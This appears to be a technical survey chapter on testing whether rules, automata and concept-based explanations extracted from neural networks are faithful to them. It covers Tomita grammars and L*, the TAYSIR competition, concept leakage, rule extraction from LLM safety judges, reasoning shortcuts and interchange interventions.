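Another problem arises when a monotonic network takes the largest value among each node's neighbours. Suppose the rule "IF parent(x, z) AND parent(z, y) THEN grandparent(x, y)" is sound. The network computes the numbers for x and y separately, so its output can't depend on whether the same person z links them. A broader rule must then also be sound, such as one that makes anybody with a child the grandparent of anybody with a parent. An evaluator who only checked the planted rule would record a success. Testing broader versions of each planted rule, with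 the shared variable split in two, would reveal the error.

### Generated tests: RuDaS and BAShapes

RuDaS, the Cornelio and Thost benchmark described earlier, generates both the facts and the rules, so its data doesn't contain unplanted patterns from an older graph, as LogInfer's does. But its scores compare the learned rules with the planted ones, not with the model. Neural-LP scored only 0.103 for meaning. The model may have failed to learn the planted rules, or it may have learned them but lost them in extraction, since its extracted rules can be unsound and incomplete. Comparing the model's own predictions with the consequences of the planted rules would help show which happened.

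The planted pattern in BAShapes is a shape rather than a rule. The 700-node graph is made by attaching house-shaped motifs to a random base graph. The network sorts the nodes into four classes, and its only input feature is each node's number of links. Cavalcante and Rocha extracted rules from a network that was 100% accurate. Their own method, AXSGC, achieved perfect fidelity with six rules, and an earlier method, LogicXGNN, did so with four.

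LogicXGNN was designed mainly for networks that classify whole graphs. It describes each node by the pattern of links around it and by a few values from inside the network, then fits a decision tree to the network's predictions. AXSGC first finds a minimal sufficient explanation for each prediction, then fits a tree to the features in those explanations.

Perfect fidelity doesn't establish Cavalcante and Rocha's conclusion that both methods rediscover the motifs. The broadest AXSGC rule covers 280 nodes and doesn't describe a house. It assigns a node to the base graph if the node's explanation includes the node's high number of links but no direct neighbour with two links. Since the network made no errors, a tree trained on the true labels might have been just as faithful.

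Another weakness of the AXSGC score is that a node's explanation depends on the class the network predicted for it, so the network's answer helps determine the inputs to the rules. Applying the rules to a new node requires running the network first. This also affects the method's fidelity on real data, including its lead over LogicXGNN. A fairer test would use rules whose conditions can be read directly from the graph.

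The rules are also not guaranteed to hold for other graphs, and 700 nodes from a single graph are a narrow test. BAShapes is synthetic, so an evaluator can easily generate new graphs with more houses, a denser base or incomplete houses, and check whether the same rules still predict the network's outputs.

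## Testing automata extracted from sequence models

Strings of symbols, like knowledge graphs, can be any size. The usual explanation of a network that reads them is a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. This one accepts strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row:

| State | Strings that lead there | After a 0 | After a 1 | Answer if the string ends |
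|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empty, or ending in 1 | B | A | Accept |
| B | Ending in one 0 | C | A | Accept |
| C | Ending in two 0s | D | A | Accept |
| D | Containing 000 | D | D | Reject |

A *language* is a set of strings, and it is *regular* if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings. The language of balanced brackets is not regular, because a finite automaton would have to count open brackets without limit.

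The automaton above recognizes the fourth of the seven Tomita grammars, which date from 1982. Researchers often use them as planted rules for small recurrent networks. The grammars accept strings with:

1. only 1s;
2. the pair 10 repeated any number of times;
3. no odd run of 1s followed later by an odd run of 0s;
4. no three 0s in a row;
5. an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s;
6. a difference between the number of 0s and 1s that is divisible by three;
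7. a run of 0s, a run of 1s, a run of 0s and a run of 1s, any of which can be empty.

An extracted automaton is easy to check against a Tomita grammar but much harder to check against the network. To check it against the grammar, a program runs the extracted automaton and the grammar's automaton side by side and looks for a reachable pair of states where one accepts and the other rejects. Two five-state automata have at most 25 pairs.

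### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Two strings lead to the same state of the smallest possible automaton if no continuation tells them apart. In the example, 0 and 10 lead to the same state, but 0 and 00 don't, because adding another 0 makes only the second string unacceptable. The L* algorithm, which Angluin published in 1987, finds these states by asking two kinds of question. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes the procedure, which for a network works as follows:

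1. The learner asks *membership queries*: does the network accept this string? Running the network gives the answer.
2. It builds a hypothesis automaton that fits the answers.
3. It asks an *equivalence query*: does the hypothesis agree with the network on every string?
4. If not, it receives a counterexample, uses it to separate states, and repeats the process.

Suppose the network computes the fourth Tomita grammar. It accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so the first hypothesis has a single state and accepts everything. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 000. In one version of the algorithm, the learner then tries the endings of the counterexample after each string it knows:

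| String | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 00 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 000 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The four rows differ, so the new hypothesis has four states, and it is correct.

The equivalence query is the difficult step because nobody knows how to answer it exactly for networks in general. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, approximated it using the network's hidden state, a list of numbers that a recurrent network updates after each symbol. Their program divides the possible hidden states into regions and treats each region as one state of a second, rough automaton. When the rough automaton and the hypothesis conflict, the program runs the network to find out which is wrong. If the hypothesis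 is wrong, the learner gets a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the program splits a region and starts the comparison again.

Every counterexample found this way is genuine, so every state in the final automaton reflects a real difference in the network's outputs. But the two automata can match and still both differ from the network, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge.

The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars from trained networks in under two seconds each. In a harder test on 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages, it recovered the exact language 36 times. One run stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton for a language that needs five states. The paper reports only the average for this run and two others, which is 93% agreement with the networks on strings of length 10. If the other two runs were nearly perfect, this one agreed on only about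 79% of the strings.

Random sampling is a simpler way to approximate the equivalence query. Weiss and colleagues compared it with their own method on two networks trained to recognize balanced brackets scattered among letters. The automata extracted with their method handled eight levels of nesting and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. Those extracted with random sampling handled two levels for one network, with 87.1% agreement, and three for the other, with 94.2%. Only about one in three million random strings of length 10 is balanced with three levels of nesting, so random sampling is unlikely to find the necessary counterexample.

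The search also found errors in networks that had seemed perfect. One network correctly classified 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The extraction failed on this network. After three minutes, the learner produced an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings.

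### What a sampled equivalence query guarantees

As in any fidelity test, finding no disagreement in a random sample limits the likely disagreement rate. However, a learner may ask many equivalence queries, and each gives a bad hypothesis, one that disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of strings, another chance to pass. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, therefore use a larger sample each time. For the i-th query, the sample size is

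n = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

With this sample size, a bad hypothesis has at most a δ/2ⁱ chance of passing the i-th query. These chances add up to at most δ, however many queries the learner makes. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the first query takes 530 strings and the tenth takes 1,154.

The procedure is guaranteed to have at most a 1% chance of approving an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than 1% of strings from that distribution. This doesn't mean that the automaton has the right states. The guarantee doesn't apply if the extraction runs out of time before passing a query.

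### String length and class balance

Any fidelity claim depends on the choice of distribution, and with strings, length alone can reverse a ranking. For example, a network that computes the fourth Tomita grammar rejects strings with three 0s in a row. The table compares two incorrect automata, one that rejects every string and a nearly correct one that rejects only strings with four 0s in a row, by their fidelity to this network on all strings of each length.

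| Length | Strings the network accepts | Fidelity of "reject everything" | Fidelity of "no four 0s in a row" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 49.2% | 50.8% | 73.7% |
| 20 | 21.3% | 78.7% | 69.1% |
| 30 | 9.2% | 90.8% | 73.1% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 84.5% |

Longer strings are more likely to contain 000, so the network rejects a larger share of them. From length 20 onwards, an automaton that rejects every string matches the network more often overall than the nearly correct one does. Separate figures for accepted and rejected strings show the difference between the two. At length 20, the nearly correct automaton matches the network on all the strings the network accepts and 61% of those it rejects, while the automaton that rejects everything matches it on none of the accepted strings.

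The first Tomita grammar is more extreme, because it accepts only one string of each length. Weiss and colleagues' training set for it had 14 accepted strings out of 613, so an automaton that rejects every string would be 97.7% accurate on that set.

Sampling evenly from all strings up to a maximum length produces mostly long strings. About half of all binary strings with up to 20 symbols have exactly 20. Evaluators can instead choose a length first, then a string of that length, and report fidelity for each length. When accepted strings are rare, evaluators can generate them deliberately. For balanced brackets, Weiss and colleagues wrote a program to produce accepted strings, then changed those strings slightly to get rejected ones.

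### Testing whether a network tracks the right states

An automaton also implies that the network treats certain strings as equivalent. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this implication for networks that generate sequences one symbol at a time. It uses automata known to describe the data, but an evaluator could use an extracted automaton instead.

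The usual test checks whether the network's next symbol is valid. Vafa and colleagues show its weakness with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions. A test may need to look many moves ahead to tell two positions apart.

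They proposed two tests that look further ahead:

- **Compression** uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The evaluator generates continuations from the network after the first sequence, then checks whether the network also allows them after the second.
- **Distinction** uses two sequences that lead to different states. The evaluator looks for the shortest continuations that are valid after the first sequence but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the network also tells apart, and precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct.

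The main experiment used turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination. The researchers trained transformers on shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random walks.

| Training routes | Valid next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
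|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The first column is rounded, and no network was perfect. The three are indistinguishable by that measure but differ greatly on the other tests.

The compression score is much stricter than next-turn accuracy, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The evaluator samples 30 continuations for each pair of sequences, and a single failure gives the pair a score of zero. A continuation fails if the network gives any of its turns a probability of 1% or less after the second sequence. If failures were independent and equally likely everywhere, a score of 50% would mean only about 2.3% of continuations failed. The random-walk network may therefore be closer to the true map than its score suggests.

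But a test with detours supports the ranking. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest paths. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in language models of the time, using puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 21% on compression and 56% on distinction recall. The best compression score in their table is 53%, for Qwen 1.5 (110B), although they write that no model exceeded 40%.

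### The TAYSIR competition

In 2023, Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, in *TAYSIR Competition*, invited teams to extract simpler models from networks that the organizers had trained. One track had 11 networks that accept or reject strings, and the other had ten that assign probabilities. Seven teams submitted more than 700 models. The organizers ranked them by a score in which lower is better:

score = ½ × error + ¼ × (model's memory / network's memory) + ¼ × (model's time / network's time)

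On the first track, the error is one minus the model's fidelity to the network. On the second, it is the average squared difference between the model's outputs and the network's, multiplied by a constant to make it large enough to affect the score.

*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning team's work, and *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) describes the runners-up's. Both teams learned automata from queries. The table compares the errors and sizes of their automata on seven networks from the first track. Figures marked "about" are estimated from the number of learning rounds.

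| Network | Muškardin: error | Muškardin: states | Mayr: error | Mayr: states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.50% | 7,708 | 8.44% | 38,400 |
| 2 | 0% | 8 | 0% | 9 |
| 6 | 0.002% | 18 | 0.001% | 2 |
| 8 | 32.68% | Not given | 32.70% | 1 |
| 9 | 0.75% | About 200 | 3.07% | 33,700 |
| 10 | 1.49% | About 1,500 | 5.23% | 18,300 |
| 11 | 0.84% | About 500 | 2.20% | 16,000 |

Perfect fidelity on a test set doesn't identify a unique automaton, as the results for network 2 show. The two teams extracted automata with eight and nine states, and Muškardin and colleagues found ten states when they tested equivalence more thoroughly. On network 6, a two-state automaton made only one error in 100,000, but a thorough search found many counterexamples even to the 18-state automaton. Mayr and colleagues had accepted their automata for networks 2 to 7 after sampled equivalence queries at ε = δ = 0.01, but they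 sampled only strings of length 22, so their guarantee covers only that length.

Network 1 shows the risk of reusing test data. The automaton with 7,708 states agreed with the network on every string in the validation set, which the team had also used to look for counterexamples, but it was wrong 7.5% of the time on the hidden test set.

The best model that Mayr and colleagues found for network 8 rejects every string. Another team, kawa_yo, had exactly the same error rate and took first place because its model used less memory. The automaton from Muškardin and colleagues came third. The published error rates are consistent with a test set of 4,774 strings, on which that automaton made one fewer error than a model that rejects every string.

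The results also suggest that a model that always gave the same answer would have done well on networks 9 and 10. On network 9, kawa_yo had an error of 7.26% and the organizers' baseline 92.74%. These add up to 100%, as they would if one model accepted everything and the other rejected everything. On network 10, both had an error of 6.80%. The winners' errors of 0.75% and 1.49% are still much lower, but 93% fidelity on either network would mean very little.

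The score is a poor guide to whether people can read the extracted models. Memory use included a fixed overhead of about 120 MB, so the winners' automaton with 7,708 states used 122 MB and their eight-state one used 120 MB. Small differences in memory use decided the ranking on most of the networks that several teams copied almost perfectly. Kawa_yo came first on seven of the 11 networks in this track. Muškardin and colleagues came first on the other four, and on nine of the ten in the second track.

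### Extracting automata from transformers

The competition included two transformers. One was tiny and accepted or rejected strings, and a two-state automaton reproduced its answers on the whole test set. The other was larger and assigned probabilities. The winners' automaton for it had 1,412 states, and its squared error was only 28% lower than the baseline's.

Transformers have no hidden state that they update after each symbol, so the search that Weiss and colleagues used can't be applied to them directly. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a substitute model that does have such a state. The substitute imitates how the transformer's summary of a string changes as the string grows, and L* then extracts an automaton from the substitute. They describe these state changes as a simulation, because the transformer processes all the symbols at once.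 Even a faithful automaton may therefore not describe the steps the transformer takes.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a formal reduction from transformers that generate text to automata with numerical weights. The reduction's complexity grows exponentially with one of the parameters, so it is not yet a practical way to verify language models.

Da Silva and Yovine use sampled equivalence queries, without looking inside the network, to extract grammars for nested brackets, which finite automata can't describe. The method they built on queried the network only about strings with correctly matched brackets and recorded all other strings as rejected without checking. If a network accepted every string, that method would return a grammar for correctly matched strings, and the grammar would agree with the network on every string tested.

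Their version also tests the network on mismatched strings. If the network accepts even one, no grammar of this type can describe it fully. If it accepts none, that is weaker evidence, because the learner chooses which strings to try instead of sampling them at random. For one transformer trained on brackets, the older method produced an automaton with two states, while the new one needed up to 53 to include the network's behaviour on mismatched strings. The grammars from the two methods agreed on all 2,000 sampled trees, which represent correctly matched strings. This agreement doesn't measure the fidelity of either grammar to the transformer.

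In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) looked for known states inside small transformers. X trained the networks on sequences from a four-state process that moves between states at random and emits symbols. X then grouped the networks' internal activity into four clusters, matched the clusters to the true states, and measured how often each cluster followed another. The table shows how far these frequencies were from the true transition probabilities, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

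| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

All the trained networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. In the first row, the recovered process is far better than the shuffled control, but an untrained network gives nearly the same result, so the match can't be evidence of what training taught the network. Only the middle row shows a clear benefit from training.

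## Testing rules stated over concepts

A program can read a jacket colour or a run of 0s directly from the input, but many rules about images and ordinary text have conditions that can't be checked this way. Applying "IF the photo contains a wheel THEN car" or "IF the message asks for medical advice THEN refuse" requires a *concept detector* to decide whether the concept holds. The detector may be a person, a separate classifier, a language model or part of the network itself.

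The detector reports a list of concepts g(x) for each input x, and the evaluator compares the rules' output R(g(x)) with the network's output N(x). A mismatch can come from the rules or the detector, and errors in the two can also cancel out. Suppose a network stops a car at red lights, the extracted rule is "IF no red light THEN stop", and the detector reports a red light exactly when there is none. The rule and detector together match the network perfectly, but someone reading the rule would wrongly conclude that the network stops the car when there is no red light.

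### A protocol that separates the errors

The evaluator draws a random sample of inputs, records the network's answers, and asks people who can't see those answers to label the concepts. The same rules then get three fidelity scores:

1. With the human labels, the score shows how well the rules describe the network to a reader who understands the concepts in the ordinary way.
2. With the detector's labels, it shows how well the rules and the detector together predict the network.
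3. With the detector's labels shuffled at random among the inputs, it shows how much agreement comes from common answers alone.

The evaluator should also report how often the detector agrees with the human labels on each concept.

For example, suppose a network refuses 500 of 1,000 messages, and the explanation is "IF the message asks for medical advice THEN refuse, OTHERWISE answer". People find requests for medical advice in 500 messages, and the network refuses 300 of these. Somebody mistakenly trained the medical advice detector to predict whether the network refuses, so it reports medical advice in 480 of the refused messages and 20 of the answered ones, whatever they are about.

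| Source of the concept labels | Refusals matched | Answers matched | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| Detector | 480 of 500 | 480 of 500 | 96% |
| Detector, shuffled | about 250 of 500 | about 250 of 500 | about 50% |

The rule is poor, since someone applying it by hand would do only slightly better than guessing. The 96% comes from the detector, whose "medical advice" label is a copy of the network's answer. That label matches people's judgment on only about 59% of messages, but if the explanation lists nine other concepts that the detector always gets right, the mean concept accuracy is still about 96%.

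The opposite pattern, such as 95% with human labels and 70% with the detector's, means the rules are good and the detector needs work. People disagree about concepts too, so two people should label part of the sample. If they differ on a tenth of the messages, a gap of a few points between the first two scores means little.

Long lists of concepts need another control. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers a network that represents each image as d numbers, from which a linear classifier can separate the classes. It states that random, meaningless concepts preserve this separation with high probability once their number is on the order of d. An evaluator with hundreds of concepts should therefore refit the rules using random concepts. If the refitted rules do equally well, the names of the original concepts add nothing to the explanation.

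### Leakage

Researchers call the detector's fault in this example *leakage*. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a detector leaks the task label Y when its output Ĉ carries more information about Y than the true concept C does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here I is mutual information. In the example, the true concept has 0.03 bits of mutual information with the network's answer, Y, and the detector's version has 0.76, out of a possible 1.

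An accurate detector can leak too, if the rules use its scores instead of yes-or-no labels. Suppose it gives 0.9 to medical requests that the network refuses and 0.7 to those that it answers. A threshold of 0.5 correctly labels all of these requests as medical, but a rule with the condition "score above 0.8" separates the ones the network refuses from the ones it answers. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Rounding the scores to yes or no before applying the rules prevents this kind of leak.

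A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured label leakage in four concept-based models. Three scored between 0.052 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Logic explained networks

*Logic Explained Networks* (2021) introduced a family of networks that take concepts as inputs and explain their outputs with logical formulas. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) developed a version that uses few concepts for each class. For bird photos, a network g scores 312 attributes, such as wing colour, and a second network f predicts the species from those scores.

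To extract a formula, a program drops the least relevant concepts, rounds the remaining concepts' scores to yes or no, and records f's prediction for each combination in the data. Each combination with a positive prediction becomes a series of conditions joined by AND. The program then joins these series with OR, starting with the most common, as long as the formula's accuracy on validation data improves.

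The fidelity score is the protocol's second score, used without the first. It compares the formula with f. Both receive their concepts from g, so the score can't detect errors in g's output, such as the wrong wing colour.

Fidelity was 79.1% on intensive-care records, 90.9% on data about democracies, 99.6% on whether a digit is odd or even, and 99.9% on birds. An earlier logic-based network scored between 51.6% and 77.3%. The intensive-care data needed no image detector, so the low fidelity there must come from other steps, such as rounding scores and dropping concepts. The bird result may be less impressive than it looks, because if each of the 200 species is treated as a separate yes-or-no question, a formula that always outputs "no" would score about 99.5%.

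Barbiero and colleagues also measured how well the formulas predict the true labels. That score includes g's mistakes but mixes them with errors in f and in the formula. They report that, on the digit task, only their method found the correct formula, in which a digit is odd if it is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9.

*LogicCBMs* (2025) builds logical operations into the classifier, which makes a mismatch between formula and classifier less likely. The concepts may still not mean what their names suggest.

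Concepts found automatically in a network's internal activity can leave out information that the network's predictions depend on. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, took images that a network classified correctly and rebuilt its internal activity from the concepts found by CRAFT, an earlier method. When they ran the rest of the network on the rebuilt activity, it classified only 40% of the images in the class "Train" correctly. With their own method, it classified all of them correctly, but they had designed that method to preserve the network's predictions.

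### Rules for language models that act as judges

Language models now often judge text, for example by flagging harmful messages. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from two such judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard.

Their first algorithm, CLoVE, explains individual verdicts. A separate language model proposes concepts in favour of each possible verdict, and LIME finds the words that most affected the judge. A language model then keeps only the concepts that those words support. When a judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish, CLoVE attributed the verdict to "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

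GloVE, the second algorithm, combines many of these explanations into general rules. It groups similar concepts, and a language model suggests names for each group. Another program, FactReasoner, estimates which name follows from the most concepts in the group. GloVE outputs a list of rules such as "harmful IF weapon request DESPITE video-game context".

The word "despite" is misleading here. GloVE applies this rule only when the message contains the "if" concept and at least one "despite" concept, but in ordinary English the rule would cover weapon requests with or without a video game. A reader may therefore apply a different rule from the program.

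The baseline, GELPE, builds a decision tree from important words instead of concepts. The table shows how often each method's rules matched the judge's verdict on seven collections of prompts.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
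| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

GloVE is far better for Granite Guardian, averaging 85% against GELPE's 52%. For LlamaGuard, GELPE is ahead on five of the seven datasets and averages 80% against GloVE's 78%. However, these percentages overstate how well GELPE does on some datasets. On XSTest, its F1 score for LlamaGuard was only 0.08, against 0.66 for GloVE, so its rules reproduced very few of the judge's positive verdicts.

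Small differences in the table shouldn't count for much, because GloVE's fidelity to Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod fell from 83% to 74% in a second experiment.

A rule that always gives the same answer would also be a useful baseline. In that second experiment, a version of GloVE without FactReasoner had zero fidelity to Granite Guardian on SimpleSafetyTests. The most likely explanation is that the judge always answered "harmful" and the rules always answered "harmless". If so, always answering "harmful" would score 100%, more than GloVE's 95%.

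Applying the finished rules requires checking each new message for the concepts. The paper's main text says only that "we verify" their presence, without naming the model or person who does it. If a language model does the checking, it might report "distressing imagery" because the whole message seems harmful, and the fidelity score would then include the same kind of leak as in the medical example. Gajcin and colleagues write that CLoVE verifies that its concepts are causally sufficient to change the verdict, but the check they describe is weaker. It tests whether important words support a concept, not whether removing the concept changes the verdict.

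Their user study is the closest they come to testing the rules with human concept labels. Eighteen people each read rules from one of the two methods and predicted the judge's verdict on ten XSTest prompts, so they had to decide for themselves which concepts applied. Readers of GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and readers of GELPE's rules 58% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Random guessing between the two verdicts would be right about 50% of the time.

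### Right labels from wrong concepts

A network can also get every label right by applying the correct rules to the wrong concepts, which is called a *reasoning shortcut*. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a set of tasks with known concepts and rules for studying this problem. In one task, a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network can report every pedestrian as a red light and still stop whenever it should. This mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. If the same network drove an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, it would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

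None of the protocol's three fidelity scores reveals this shortcut. The rules match the network when they use human labels, because both give the correct action, and they also match it when they use the network's own concepts. Only comparing the detector's output with human labels for each concept shows that it confuses pedestrians with red lights.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, which applies fixed rules to concepts from a neural network. When it was trained to add two digits on a restricted set of pairs, its F1 score was 0.94 for the sums but 0.06 for the digits. On simulated driving scenes, it scored 0.80 for actions and 0.49 for concepts, and the action score fell to 0.62 when the rules were replaced with rules for an ambulance.

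The rsbench program countrss counts how many ways of reading the concepts fit the training labels, before anyone trains a network. If the label is positive only when all three yes-or-no concepts hold, six readings fit, because the three concepts can swap places in six ways. If the label depends on whether an odd number of concepts hold, 24 readings fit, because reversing any two values also leaves the label unchanged. With a single training example, the count for this odd-number rule rises to 192.

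When a network learns its rules as well as its concepts, both can be wrong, as in the inverted red-light example. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues found in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) that existing remedies often fail in this setting. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that even training on correct concept labels can produce accurate concepts without recovering the correct rules.

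In networks with fixed rules, a very small number of concept labels can make a large difference. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) compares an earlier method that uses no labelled concepts with its own method, Soft-PNet, which uses one labelled image per concept and altered copies of that image.

| Task | No labelled concepts: concept accuracy | No labelled concepts: label accuracy | Soft-PNet: concept accuracy | Soft-PNet: label accuracy |
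|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two digits | 27.3% | 5.1% | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| Whether a small Sudoku is valid | 31.8% | 75.8% | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| Patterns of shapes and colours | Not tested | Not tested | 90.3% | 81.6% |

Soft-PNet probably owes most of its success to the labelled images. Another method that used one labelled image per concept did slightly better than Soft-PNet on the last two tasks, but worse on sums, where it scored 85.4% for digits and 73.8% for labels.

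Galván-López and colleagues treat high label accuracy with low concept accuracy as the main sign of a shortcut. The Sudoku results show this pattern, because consistently renaming the digits doesn't change whether a board is valid. On sums, the method without labelled concepts scores low on both. The test pairs combined odd and even digits, which never appeared together in training, so misread digits led to wrong sums. The gap between label and concept accuracy therefore depends on the test inputs, so evaluators should look at concept accuracy itself.

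In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) found that all 94 shortcuts in networks trained on rsbench's digit arithmetic occurred where the digits' product was zero. If one digit is 0, the network can misread the other without changing the product. When Xu altered the rule so that 7 took the role of 0, every shortcut shifted to inputs containing a 7. An evaluator who can collect only a few human labels could start with inputs like these, on which the rule gives the same answer whatever the value of one of its concepts.

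## Testing whether the rules describe the network's internal computation

As the example of the two switches showed, rules can match a network on every possible input without describing its steps. Here are two programs that answer "positive" when exactly one switch is on:

```
Program A:  either = x1 OR x2
            both   = x1 AND x2
            output = either AND NOT both

Program B:  first  = x1 AND NOT x2
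            second = x2 AND NOT x1
            output = first OR second
```

The programs differ only in their intermediate steps. To find out which one describes a particular network, an evaluator has to change something inside the network and observe the effect on its output.

### Interchange interventions

Suppose the network has two hidden units. Unit h1 comes on if at least one switch is on, h2 comes on if both are, and the output is positive when h1 is on and h2 is off. An evaluator who didn't know this could test whether h1 holds the value called "either" in program A:

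1. Run the network on a *base* input with both switches off. Both hidden units stay off, and the output is negative.
2. Run it on a *source* input with both switches on, and record the state of h1, which is on.
3. Run the base input again, but force h1 into the recorded state. Now h1 is on and h2 is off, so the output is positive.
4. Make the same swap in program A. "Either" is true, from the source, and "both" is false, from the base, so the program's output is positive too.

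This procedure is called an interchange intervention. Program A passes this test, but program B fails it if we assume that h1 holds "first". "First" is false for both inputs, so the swap shouldn't change the output, but it does.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, describe the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the program give the same output) / (swaps tried)

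Four inputs give 16 pairs of base and source, so we can try them all.

| Claim being tested | All 16 swaps | Swaps that should change the output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 holds "either" | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| h1 holds "first" | 10 of 16 | 2 of 5 |
| A unit that has no effect on the output holds "either" | 11 of 16 | 0 of 5 |

The last row shows how uninformative swaps inflate the score. Under program A, only five of the 16 swaps should change the output, so a unit that has no effect on the output scores 69%. Reporting a separate score for the swaps that should change the output avoids this inflation.

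Swaps can also create states that never occur naturally. Copying h1's value from a run with both switches off into one with both on leaves h1 off and h2 on, a combination that no input produces. In a larger network, such a state might activate connections that play no part in the network's normal computation.

### Networks compiled from a known program

Researchers can check whether a method finds the right internal steps by testing it on networks compiled from known programs. Most of these networks start from RASP, a programming language for the operations of a transformer, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. A RASP program can select positions in a string, combine the information found there, and apply a function at each position. The compiler in *Tracr* (2023) converts these programs into the weights of a standard transformer, so researchers can compare an explanation of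 the network with the program it was compiled from.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used the Tracr compiler to generate a large set of programs and their corresponding weights, then trained a model to recover each program from its weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. In roughly 40% of the test cases, the recovered program therefore gave the right outputs but differed from the original. Some of these differences may be trivial, such as the order of two lines, but others may be different algorithms, so only the exact matches are certain to have the right steps.

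Compiled networks are also unusually easy to interpret. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that they never store several features in overlapping sets of units, which trained networks seem to do. Compression makes the weights and activations look more like those of trained networks, but components that were entirely zero remain in the compressed network. A method may succeed on compiled networks only because of these zeros, so success doesn't show that it would work on trained networks, though failure still counts seriously against it.

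### Networks trained to follow a known program

InterpBench is a set of 86 more realistic transformers, 85 of which follow RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, a separate collection. The last transformer follows a simplified version of a *circuit* (the set of components that carry out a task) that researchers had proposed for a language task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", the network should answer "Mary".

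Before training each network, Gupta and colleagues chose which component would hold which variable of the program. During training, they made matching interchange interventions on the network and the program and penalized the network whenever the two outputs differed. Because components outside the planned circuit could still affect the output, they also swapped the states of those components and penalized any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of intervention gave the right result on every validation input.

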